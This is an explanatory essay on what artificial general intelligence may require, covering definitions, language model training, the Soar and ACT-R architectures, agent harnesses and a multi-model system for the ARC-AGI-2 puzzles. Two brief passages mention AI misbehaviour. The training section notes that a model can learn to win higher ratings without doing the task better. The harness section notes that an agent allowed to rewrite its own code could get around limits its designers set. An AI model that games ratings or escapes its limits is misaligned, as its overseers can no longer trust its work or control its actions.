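# Cognitive architecture, learning, reasoning and social interaction: the research thought necessary for artificial general intelligence

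## What general intelligence and a missing breakthrough mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, software that does one kind of task. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the chess computer Deep Blue as a classic case. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but would have needed substantial reprogramming to work on another problem.

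The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted general machines, but most of the field later settled for narrower goals. Researchers who kept to the general goal have long said that such a machine would need a cognitive architecture, which is the fixed structure of a mind or agent: its memories, its processes and how they work together. They say it would also have to keep learning throughout its life, reason about new problems and deal with other agents. Some researchers think that at least one of these requirements still lacks a workable method, so AGI will have to wait for a breakthrough. Whether they are right depends partly on how AGI is defined and how big a discovery must be to count as a breakthrough.

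### Four definitions

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud described AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organizing a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He judged such systems by whether they could replace people at work, and said they need not copy the brain, be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to the job.

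In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In the preface to that book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) loosely define AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. They deliberately left out any comparison with human ability, arguing that people's competence varies so much from task to task that "human-level" is very hard to define for a machine built differently from a person.

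Two recent definitions return to humans as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". The researchers divide this into ten areas taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from statistical analysis of a century of cognitive tests. They deliberately leave out motor skills, touch and specialized know-how of economic value.

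*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, replaces the imagined educated adult with a measured population. It proposes giving the same tasks to machines and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then locating each machine in the human distribution on each of ten mental faculties. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone.

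A system might equal an educated adult in everything it reads, hears, sees and says, but be unable to steer a robot arm well enough to pour coffee. It would lack nothing under the Hendrycks definition, which does not cover controlling an arm. Burnell and colleagues count motor movements as part of the faculty they call generation, so under their framework the system could have a serious weakness. Under Gubrud's definition, whether the weakness matters would depend on whether the work needs an arm, and planning a battle does not. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition could include the system as it is, provided it can direct itself and learn new kinds of problem. A roboticist and a psychologist could therefore agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether AGI needs another discovery.

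### How a language model is made and used

Most of the systems that people now compare with these definitions are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve tasks. The network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

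Training starts with prediction. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If the text is "she put the kettle on the stove" and the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. With a probability of 0.8, the loss would be about 0.2. The program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight slightly that way, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the answer. A network that predicts textbooks, computer code and conversations well has to learn a good deal of what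 they are about.

The model produced by this stage continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers next train it on examples of instructions followed by good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that led to reward become more likely. For example, the model might write eight attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer. A verifier (a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct) gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the method compares each attempt with this average, so each right attempt counts as 0.75 above it and each wrong one as 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the weights in proportion to these differences, making the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones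 less likely.

Developers don't need to show the model how to solve the problem, but they do need a way to check the result. Checking is easy for a sum or for software with tests, but hard for a letter that has to be tactful. For the letter, developers rely on people's ratings or on a second model trained to imitate those ratings, and the model being trained can learn to get higher ratings without doing the task better.

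The weights normally stay fixed after training. The model produces one token at a time, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next one. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Everything the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request and its chain of thought, has to fit into its context window.

A model with fixed weights can still improve at a task by using material in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. A model given the grammar and word list of an invented language may translate a new sentence correctly, but it loses that skill in a new session without those pages. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, compare this to amnesia. They call the use of long context windows in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion" that is impractical over weeks or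 months. Developers can work around part of the problem with a harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The harness can save notes to a file and put them back into the context window next time, without changing the weights.

### Where the list of abilities comes from

The list of needed abilities comes mostly from watching people, not from a theory of intelligence. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel drew on the psychologists Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg to list five abilities. These include learning from the environment, from teachers and from other intelligent systems, and getting better at new types of problem with experience. They treat learning as indispensable and admit that the whole list may be a little too anthropomorphic.

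A workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009 produced a fuller list, which Adams and eleven co-authors wrote up in 2012. They wanted a roadmap to AGI that researchers with incompatible approaches could share. They adopted the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's goal of building systems that people can teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Choosing a starting point was harder because each approach assumed a different one, and they settled on child development. One axis of the roadmap follows the stages that Jean Piaget described, from the infant's grasping and crawling to the adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what a child gains from speech, skilled helpers and the tools of its culture.

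To help researchers devise tests, the workshop also listed 14 areas of competence: perception, actuation (moving and using tools), memory, attention, reasoning, planning, learning, communication, social interaction, motivation, emotion, modelling of self and other, building or creation, and quantitative skill. Each area has several parts. Learning, for example, can happen through imitation, reinforcement, dialogue, media such as textbooks, or experiment. In one suggested test, a pupil in a virtual preschool builds a pyramid of blocks, to see whether spoken instruction makes it learn faster than imitation and reinforcement alone. Reasoning includes deduction, induction (finding a general rule from cases) and abduction (finding the likeliest explanation), along with reasoning about causes and physical objects. Social interaction includes communication, appropriateness, social inference, cooperation,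 competition and relationships.

Adams and colleagues call the list an intuitive aid for inventing tasks and say it is most likely neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. They also refuse to order the areas, because some approaches begin with perception and movement and others with language and inference.

Later lists overlap with theirs but divide the abilities differently. Burnell and colleagues include learning and reasoning among eight basic faculties, and treat social cognition as a composite that draws on several of them. Hendrycks and colleagues have no social area. They put theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, under "on-the-spot reasoning", and much of what the others call learning under long-term memory storage. Reasoning and some form of learning appear in every list, but this is only mild evidence that they matter because the lists aren't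 independent. They all start from the human mind and draw on much the same psychology.

Architecture enters the roadmap through John Laird and Robert Wray's requirements for cognitive architectures, which the workshop adopted with small changes, and is not one of the 14 areas. The subject covers both structures that researchers have designed by hand and those they now assemble from a language model and a harness. Learning covers how a system gains lasting knowledge without losing what it already knows, and how little experience it needs to pick up a task. It also includes world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change, especially after an action. Reasoning includes planning over long tasks and noticing one's own mistakes, which is part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Social interaction includes theory of mind, negotiation,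 cooperation and learning from others.

Architecture, learning, reasoning and social interaction are hard to separate in practice, as one of the roadmap's scenarios illustrates. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and the workshop turned this into a test. The robot must explain itself to the householder and respond properly if it has knocked on the wrong door. It has to understand a remark such as "the coffee's in that cabinet over there" together with the gesture. If the pot's lid is missing, it should work out, or know from pots it has seen before, that a drip pot works without one and a percolator does not. It may ask questions but may not have physical help. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could make coffee in most homes after a week of demonstrations and practice. They think the real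 advance would be in coordination, since the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them, and use all its skills toward one goal. An architecture provides this coordination. Even a robot that reasoned well would fail if it could not understand the householder's answers or remember them.

### Abilities and mechanisms

The requirements that the workshop adopted include both abilities a system must show and mechanisms it must contain. "New tasks do not require re-programming of the agent" describes an ability, while "Realize a symbol system" describes a mechanism. Arguments about what AGI needs often shift between the two.

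Memory illustrates the difference between an ability and the mechanism behind it. Suppose a user tells an assistant about a nut allergy and asks it for a recipe a month later. The assistant shows the ability if it leaves out the nuts. It could do this because the first conversation changed the model's weights, or because the harness saved the allergy to a file and retrieved it later. Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it accomplishes and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They concede the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Khoja and Hiscott lean the other way and think a dedicated solution for long-term memory is essential, "perhaps in the form of durable weight updates". Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about workarounds, and test many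 narrow abilities separately because a system might use some compensating strategy to pass a broad task.

Pennachin and Goertzel trace the argument for looking only at behaviour to Alan Turing. He wanted intelligence defined by what a program does, and proposed his conversational test to people who thought machine intelligence impossible. But any actual test has a finite number of tasks. Adams and colleagues describe the "big switch statement", a collection of specialized programs with a simple selector in front, which could pass a long list of tasks without any general ability. They partly address this by including tasks that demand learning and generalization, so that even the specialized programs would have to learn a great deal. Mechanism also matters in practice because, as Laird and Wray warned, a design that meets some of the requirements may not extend to the rest. A team can therefore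 make steady progress on a scorecard with a system that will never complete it.

Still, a claim that AGI needs a particular mechanism needs more evidence than a claim that it needs an ability. Its defenders have to show that other routes to the ability fail, and how human brains work does not show this. A file of notes can easily handle the allergy example. A surgeon's feel for tissue after ten years of operations is much harder to write down, so the case for changing weights is stronger there.

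### Three sizes of advance

A missing ability does not by itself mean a missing breakthrough. Existing methods may close the gap with more data and effort. Khoja, who is also a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, and Hiscott sort advances into three sizes, with a historical example for each of the larger two:

- **Business-as-usual research and engineering** is incremental work with known methods, such as training on better-labelled audio.
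- **A standard breakthrough** is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which produced a long chain of thought before answering.
- **A paradigm shift** reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers did. The Transformer is the network design behind most language models, and "pretrained" refers to the stage of prediction on large amounts of text.

How large an advance a gap requires depends on its cause. In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott gave the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns, on which models did worse than most people. When the models received the same puzzles as text descriptions, the best of them scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The weakness therefore seems to have been mainly in vision rather than reasoning, and they expected ordinary engineering to fix it. They reached the same verdict on every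 other gap they examined except continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from new experience without losing what was learned before. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had scored zero on that part of the Hendrycks test, and they thought a standard breakthrough would probably be enough to close the gap. They note, however, that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves may need more fundamental advances.

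The categories are useful but loose, and they are much easier to apply in hindsight. Reinforcement learning and chains of thought both existed well before 2024, so a forecaster in 2023 could reasonably have classified reasoning models as ordinary engineering. Anyone who says that continual learning is one standard breakthrough away is guessing both that known methods will fall short and that the breakthrough still needed will be modest.

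## Classical cognitive architectures

Long before language models, some researchers designed cognitive architectures by hand and then gave them knowledge for particular tasks. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar and ACT-R. Soar's developers mainly want to build capable agents, while ACT-R's mainly want to reproduce human behaviour in detail, including how long people take and when they forget.

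### Newell's case for one theory

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought that the study of the mind had produced too many small theories, which he called microtheories. One predicted how long people take to move a pointer to a target. Another explained why they learn the ends of a list before the middle, and another why almost everyone struggles to understand a grammatical sentence such as "Without her contributions failed to come in". Each could fit its own data while assuming a kind of memory or decision-making that the others ruled out, yet a single mind produces all of this behaviour. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, compare the microtheories to jigsaw pieces that different people have cut independently from one picture. Newell thought that nobody could know whether the microtheories were compatible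 without trying to combine them into one theory of the mind.

Newell therefore wanted one program that could account for memory, problem solving, language and learning with the same machinery, and around 1980 he began work on Soar with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. His long-time collaborator Herbert Simon disagreed, expecting general principles to emerge from the study of many separate programs. The Soar group also had AI in mind from early on, and Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) wrote in *Soar* that their ultimate goal was a foundation for general intelligent behaviour.

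Lehman and colleagues sum up the approach as "behavior = architecture x content", where content is what the agent knows and architecture is the machinery that uses it. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2021), in *Cognitive Architectures*, compare the architecture to the permanent parts of a building, as opposed to its furniture. If Newell was right, an architecture with a small set of permanent parts should be enough for every task, and only the content would need to change.

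### How Soar decides and learns

A Soar agent keeps its picture of the current situation in working memory and its skills in a long-term store of if-then rules. The rules propose, compare and carry out operators, which are possible steps such as moving a block, adding two numbers or looking up a fact. The agent chooses one operator at a time by repeating a decision cycle, which Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides into five phases. Lehman and colleagues' example is a baseball pitcher, Joe Rookie, who has to choose between a fast ball and a curve ball, which bends in flight. The cycle goes like this:

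1. Input: perception adds new facts to working memory, here that a left-handed batter has come up.
2. Proposal and evaluation: every rule whose conditions match the situation fires. One proposes a curve ball against any batter, and another proposes a fast ball because this batter is left-handed. Once both proposals are in working memory, they set off a rule that prefers the curve ball. The phase ends when no more rules match.
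3. Selection: a fixed procedure compares the preferences and picks the curve ball. This procedure contains nothing about baseball, only ways of ranking operators.
4. Application: the rules for carrying out the chosen operator fire, and one of them issues a command to throw.
5. Output: Soar passes the command to the robot or simulation, and the cycle starts again.

Now suppose that Joe has no rule preferring the curve ball, so he has two proposals and no way to rank them. This is an impasse. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace with the subgoal of breaking the tie, and runs the same decision cycle there. Operators in the substate copy facts from the main situation one at a time until they match a memory. The batter's left-handedness alone matches nothing. When an operator adds that the day is windy, a rule retrieves an earlier game in which Joe threw a fast ball to a left-hander in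 the wind and gave up a home run. Because that is about the worst result a pitcher can get, another rule creates a preference for the curve ball. This breaks the tie, so Soar deletes the substate and Joe throws the curve ball.

Soar also reaches an impasse when no rule proposes anything, or when the agent has chosen an operator that it cannot carry out directly. A robot told to fetch something may have no single rule for fetching. In the substate, it can work through smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. If it cannot decide which room to enter, it can simulate each move and compare the results. Soar needs no separate planning module because an agent can plan while resolving an impasse.

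When a substate produces a result, Soar also learns a new rule from it. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts they depended on from the main situation. These facts become the conditions of the new rule. In this example, the rule is to prefer the curve ball if both pitches are possible, the batter is left-handed and it is windy. The batter's name doesn't appear in the rule because the reasoning never used it. The next time these conditions hold, the rule fires immediately and Joe doesn't have to search his memory. Soar's developers call this chunking, and it resembles the way practice turns slow, deliberate steps into habit in people. But the new rule is only as good as the reasoning behind it. One home run is a poor reason to avoid fast balls on windy days, and Lehman and colleagues concede that a rule learned this way may be too general.

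### Facts and skills in ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R divides long-term memory into declarative memory, which holds facts such as "three plus four is seven", and procedural memory, which holds skills in the form of rules, such as when to look up a sum and what to do with the answer. The rules have access only to a few buffers, each of which holds one item, such as the current goal or the last fact retrieved, so they cannot search the facts directly. To add three and four, one rule requests a fact that matches those numbers, declarative memory returns it, and another rule uses it to answer. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) puts the time for one such step at about 50 milliseconds when researchers model people.

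Having a fact in memory doesn't guarantee that the agent can recall it. Its availability and retrieval time depend on its activation, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains. The part of activation that comes from past use is the base-level activation:

B = ln(*t*₁^−*d* + *t*₂^−*d* + … + *t*ₙ^−*d*)

Each *t* is the time since one use of the fact, and *d* is the decay rate, which modellers usually set to 0.5. If someone used a door code 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, those uses contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1, which add up to 1.416. B is the natural logarithm of this sum, about 0.35.

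ACT-R adds a boost from the current context and some random noise to this number to get the total activation, *A*. Recall succeeds if *A* is above a threshold set by the modeller, so the original number isn't itself a probability of recall. In the standard version, retrieval time is proportional to e^−*A*. If the person doesn't use the code for another 100 seconds, B falls to about −1.33, and recall would take about five times as long if the context stayed the same. With a threshold of 0, the person would probably remember the code at the start of those 100 seconds but not at the end.

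Under the formula, memories strengthen with practice and fade with disuse, as they do in people, and researchers can compare the numbers it produces with human measurements. The boost from context makes relevant facts easier to find. For example, someone who hears "bank" while canoeing down a river will think of a riverbank more readily than a financial institution. Soar's developers borrowed both mechanisms when they later gave Soar a store of facts.

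### What the architectures have in common

By 2017, Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma had become similar enough for Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom to describe a shared design, the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory and declarative memory. The parts communicate almost entirely through working memory. In each cycle, procedural memory selects one internal action that changes working memory, and the change may start a retrieval, a movement, a shift in perception or another action. Learning can add to the memories but cannot alter the parts or the connections between them.

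The model's boldest claim is that complex thought, including planning, language and metacognition, comes from long sequences of these simple cycles and needs no modules of its own. The agreement between the three architectures is some evidence for this design, but it would be stronger if their developers had worked independently. Soar's activation mechanism came from ACT-R, and Rosenbloom worked on both Soar and Sigma. The architectures also still differ in some details, such as working memory, which ACT-R limits to its buffers while Soar allows any number of items.

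Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, derived 12 requirements for an architecture from eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. They considered these requirements probably necessary, but not sufficient. Their original list included a "fixed structure for all tasks". Adams and colleagues changed this to a ban on reprogramming for new tasks, so that a system could still change its own structure as it developed.

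Neither Soar nor a language model in a harness fully meets all 12:

| What the requirements demand | The 12 requirements | Soar | Language model in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design for all tasks | No reprogramming for new tasks; a symbol system | Mostly met | Mostly met in behaviour, though researchers dispute whether the network contains a symbol system |
| Broad knowledge | Knowledge specific to a sense such as vision; large and diverse bodies of knowledge; general and specific knowledge; an ability to cope with knowing much or little about a task | Suitable memories, but little in them | Mostly met, most clearly for text |
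| Control of its own thinking | Beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive; layered knowledge of how to act; metacognitive knowledge | Mostly met for choosing actions, partly for other metacognition | Partly met |
| Flexible deliberation | Anything from a quick reaction to open-ended thought | Met | Mostly met, since a chain of thought can be short or long |
| Learning | Many kinds of learning; learning bit by bit during use | Learns during use, but lacks some kinds of learning | Broad learning in training, but the weights normally stay fixed in use |

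The two designs are weak in nearly opposite places: Soar agents lack general knowledge, and language models lack lasting learning on the job.

### What they achieved and why none became general

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which applies ideas from these architectures to language models, lists robotics, military simulation and intelligent tutoring among their uses. In the 1990s TacAir-Soar and a sister system for helicopters flew all US tactical air missions in simulation. They changed missions and command structure as they went and communicated in standard military language. A Soar agent called Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in English, which taught it the goal of each game, the legal moves and the meaning of terms such as "captured". It can often generalize from a single lesson, whereas most machine learning needs many examples.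 Soar agents have also run on more than 20 kinds of real robot, and some have operated for 30 days without interruption.

In 2022 Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gave it eight "yes" ratings, five "partial" and two "no" (sense of self and common sense). He cautioned that a "yes" often meant that someone had demonstrated a capability on several tasks, which doesn't prove that it would work on all of them. After 40 years of work on Soar, he wrote, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

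The most obvious obstacle is that people had to supply so much of the knowledge. TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 rules and in 2022 was still the largest Soar system ever built, but its knowledge covers little beyond flying missions. Soar has room for much more, since its memories have held millions of items and still responded in real time, and developers can load existing databases of words and facts. But they haven't managed to give an agent the everyday understanding that lets a child know a cup will spill if it tips over. Laird isn't sure whether Soar merely lacks this knowledge or cannot properly represent and learn it. Rosie also depends on people. It learns well from a teacher, but without close guidance it cannot form new abstract concepts and quickly gets stuck.

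Perception has been another weakness. Joe's rules work because something else has already turned the scene into the fact "batter left-handed". Soar has a system for handling shapes and space, which lets a robot keep track of an object hidden behind its own arm. But it has no built-in way to learn to recognize new categories of object, so a team that wants a robot to recognize mugs has to provide a mug recognizer, and do something similar for each new category.

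Adding one ability can also interfere with another. Chunking depends on the same reasoning always giving the same result. Reinforcement learning in Soar gives operators numerical values and can lead to random choices between them, so Soar doesn't use chunking on decisions made this way. More knowledge in working memory also makes matching the rules slower, which is why Soar's developers had to create a separate store for facts. ACT-R's strict buffers help it imitate human limits, but teams building practical agents often have to add special buffers for the task. Each of these problems has a reasonable workaround, but they show why abilities that succeed separately may not form a general system, which was Newell's original point.

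### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a broader explanation for failures of this kind in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that 70 years of AI research show that general methods which exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Building in expert knowledge usually helps at first, but progress then levels off, while methods based on search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go programs later succeeded through search and learning from games against themselves, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar path. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are far too complicated to write down, and that researchers should instead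 build methods that can discover them.

Architecture researchers have a good reply to part of this. Their approach separates fixed machinery from knowledge, and Soar's machinery is largely search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends. Every learning system, including the Transformer, has some structure that people designed. Built-in knowledge also has practical benefits. A Soar robot can start with rules against collisions and use reinforcement learning only for the choices those rules leave open, which makes learning faster and safer.

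Sutton's lesson counts against writing the content by hand, and much less against designing an architecture. But an architecture also determines how much content a system can learn by itself. Chunking derives new rules from knowledge the agent already has. With a thousand times the computing power, Joe could search his memories faster, but he would learn nothing about pitches he had never seen or heard of. Reinforcement learning draws on new experience, but in Soar it adjusts the values attached to rules that a developer or chunking must first supply. Training on text has been much better at turning extra data and computing power into broad knowledge. The evidence on this point supports Sutton and counts against Soar's particular learning methods as well as its hand-written rules.

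Some researchers now use language models to supply knowledge that Soar lacks. *NL2GenSym* (2025) has a language model write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, a Soar agent that reaches an impasse queries a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. This keeps Soar's ability to learn during use, but a mistaken answer can also become a permanent rule, because chunking stores the result of reasoning without checking it against the world.

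## Architectures built around language models

*NL2GenSym* and *CogRec* use a language model to supply knowledge to Soar. Most developers now do the reverse and build the rest of an agent's architecture around the language model. To work on a task for hours, the model needs a harness that stores what has happened, carries out the model's actions and calls it again. Anyone who writes a harness therefore faces much the same questions as Newell did: which memories the agent should have, what it can do, and how it chooses its next step.

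### One cycle of an agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its invoices sometimes show the wrong date. The harness first joins the developer's standing instructions, the company's request, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant saved notes into one text, called the context. The model reads the context and writes a chain of thought, perhaps suggesting that time zones are the problem. It then writes a tool call to search the company's code for the function that prints dates. A tool call is a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives it instructions.

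The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness recognizes the format, checks that the agent has permission, runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Over the next few rounds, the model might find that the function prints London dates for customers in Sydney, change a line of code and run the software's tests. It can also save a note for later sessions, such as "the server stores all times in London time". The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

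### Naming the parts

Theodore Sumers and colleagues, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe agents like this in terms taken largely from Soar. They divide an agent into memories, actions and a procedure for making decisions. The memories are of four kinds:

| Memory | What it holds | Example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Whatever is active in the current cycle | The request, the goal and the latest search result |
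| Episodic memory | Past experience | A log of last month's attempt to fix the same fault |
| Semantic memory | Facts about the world and the agent | The note about London time |
| Procedural memory | Knowledge of how to act | The model's weights and the harness's code |

Working memory differs slightly from the context window because it lasts from one model call to the next and the harness builds each input from only part of it. For example, the harness might hold a hundred search results and include only three in the model's input.

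External actions affect something outside the agent, as when it runs a tool, talks to a person or moves a robot. There are three internal actions. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to produce new content from what is in working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent can retrieve and reason as much as it needs to make a plan, and then it takes one external action or one learning action.

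Agents differ most in how they choose their next action. ReAct, an early design from 2022, reasons once, proposes one action and takes it. Tree of Thoughts proposes several next steps, has the model rate them, and can return to an earlier step if a line of reasoning fails. Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, writes small programs for skills such as making a stone sword. It saves the ones that work and can use them inside more complex programs.

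Sumers and colleagues compare the language model to Soar's rules. A rule proposes a particular change in a particular situation, while a language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Nobody has to write the rules, which removes Soar's most obvious obstacle. But people cannot read a model's weights as they can Soar's rules. The agent also loses the impasse, Soar's clear signal that it is stuck, because a language model always produces another token, whether or not there are good grounds for that token.

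Letting an agent change its own procedures is riskier than letting it save facts, since new code can contain bugs or get around limits the designers intended. Sumers and colleagues would therefore let a shop assistant agent record each customer's purchases but only read the stock list and its own code.

### Common additions and how they fail

An agent often needs more information than fits into its context window, or information newer than its training. Developers can put this information in an external store and have the harness retrieve a few relevant passages for each call. A common method converts the request and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small game world, also scored each memory by how recent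 and how important it was.

Retrieval fails when the useful passage doesn't resemble the request. A search for "wrong invoice date" could easily miss a note about the server's clock. The store may also contain both an old fact and its replacement, and the agent has to work out which one is still true. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that fetching or changing information is not the same as keeping a consistent set of beliefs. They cite Belief-R, a test on which many models did not reliably revise their conclusions when given new information.

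Long tasks create another problem because every tool result makes the context longer. When the context window is nearly full, the harness can have the model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary. But the model has to write the summary before it knows which details will matter. For example, a company might mention early on that one customer's invoices must keep the old date format for legal reasons. If the summary includes only the fact that date formats were discussed, the agent may later change that customer's invoices too. The risk of losing a detail also grows with each summary. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance that it survived ten summaries would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Saving the full record in a file helps only if something prompts the agent to look there.

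Some developers split the work between a planner, which divides the job into steps, and a critic, which checks the results. Both are often the same model with different instructions. In theory, a fresh call has a better chance of catching a mistake because it doesn't include the long reasoning that led to it. This works best when the critic can use a verifier, such as tests for software. Without one, a critic built on the same model may misinterpret the job in the same way as the planner and approve the mistake. Splitting the work also creates a risk that the planner will leave out something the next stage needs.

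Running many agents in parallel can save time, and it gives the system more chances to find a solution. If five agents each had a 40% chance of solving a problem and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. In practice their mistakes are rarely independent, especially when they use the same model. If all five misread the question in the same way, the extra four use more compute without making success more likely. Even when one agent is right, the system still has to recognize which one. Agents that work on parts of the same job can also interfere with each other, for example by making incompatible changes to the same file.

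### An orchestrated system on ARC-AGI-2

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Johan Land, an independent researcher, built to solve a benchmark of visual puzzles. The system depended on running many attempts and choosing well between them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

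The system attempts each puzzle up to 29 separate times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Google's Gemini 3 makes seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. In eight attempts the model works from the grids written out as text, in ten it works from pictures of them, and in eleven it writes a program to transform them. Different methods suit different puzzles. On a puzzle that resembled zooming in with a lens, seven of the ten picture attempts succeeded and all eleven programs failed. On another, which involved following a boundary, only programs succeeded.

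Three further calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge receives the reasoning behind all the attempts in a single context and picks two answers, giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. The two answers with the most points become the system's guesses. To save money, the system skips the remaining attempts if the early ones strongly agree. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, it stopped early on 37 test grids and solved 36 of them. On the one it got wrong, every early attempt read a legend matching symbols to colours the same way as in the examples, but the puzzle had reversed its meaning.

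By reading the reasoning, the judges can find a correct answer that counting votes would miss. On one puzzle, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one attempt was right. The judges found that most attempts had the same basic rule and differed only over what should happen at the edge of the grid. They used their two guesses to cover both possibilities, and one was correct.

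ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, announced on 3 February 2026 that the system had scored 72.9% on unpublished puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. This was the highest verified score at the time. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle. A single vendor's model overtook the system within days. Land had noted that single models sometimes almost double their score from one release to the next. He expected his design to score higher with stronger models inside it, but to have a smaller lead over the best of them.

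### How much the structure adds

A more useful comparison is with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which made most of the attempts and did all the judging. By itself it scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so the full system gained 20 points for about 20 times the cost. Some of this gain must have come from the other two models, so it doesn't measure the effect of structure alone.

Land's run on the public puzzles gives a better idea of where the gain came from. At least one attempt was right on 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. By his figures, submitting the two most common answers would have solved about 120. The judges added seven by choosing a correct answer that was not the most common, and one by combining parts of several wrong attempts into a correct answer. The judging helped, but most of the system's success came from the models and from giving them many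 different ways to attempt each puzzle.

On another 17 grids, the judges passed over a correct attempt. One puzzle's examples showed water flowing downward, and its test grid added walls that blocked the flow. Most attempts did not account for the walls, and the judges dismissed the few that did as outliers. More attempts would not have fixed these failures, because the system already had the right answer.

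Land also abandoned several designs. Asking for hints before a solution made the attempts more alike, as did identifying the objects first, then the change, then the answer. The staged version also suffered from confusing handovers between stages. Detailed instructions about how to reason worsened results on the hardest puzzles. Structure helped when it produced more search and better selection but hindered the model when it prescribed how to think, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson rather well.

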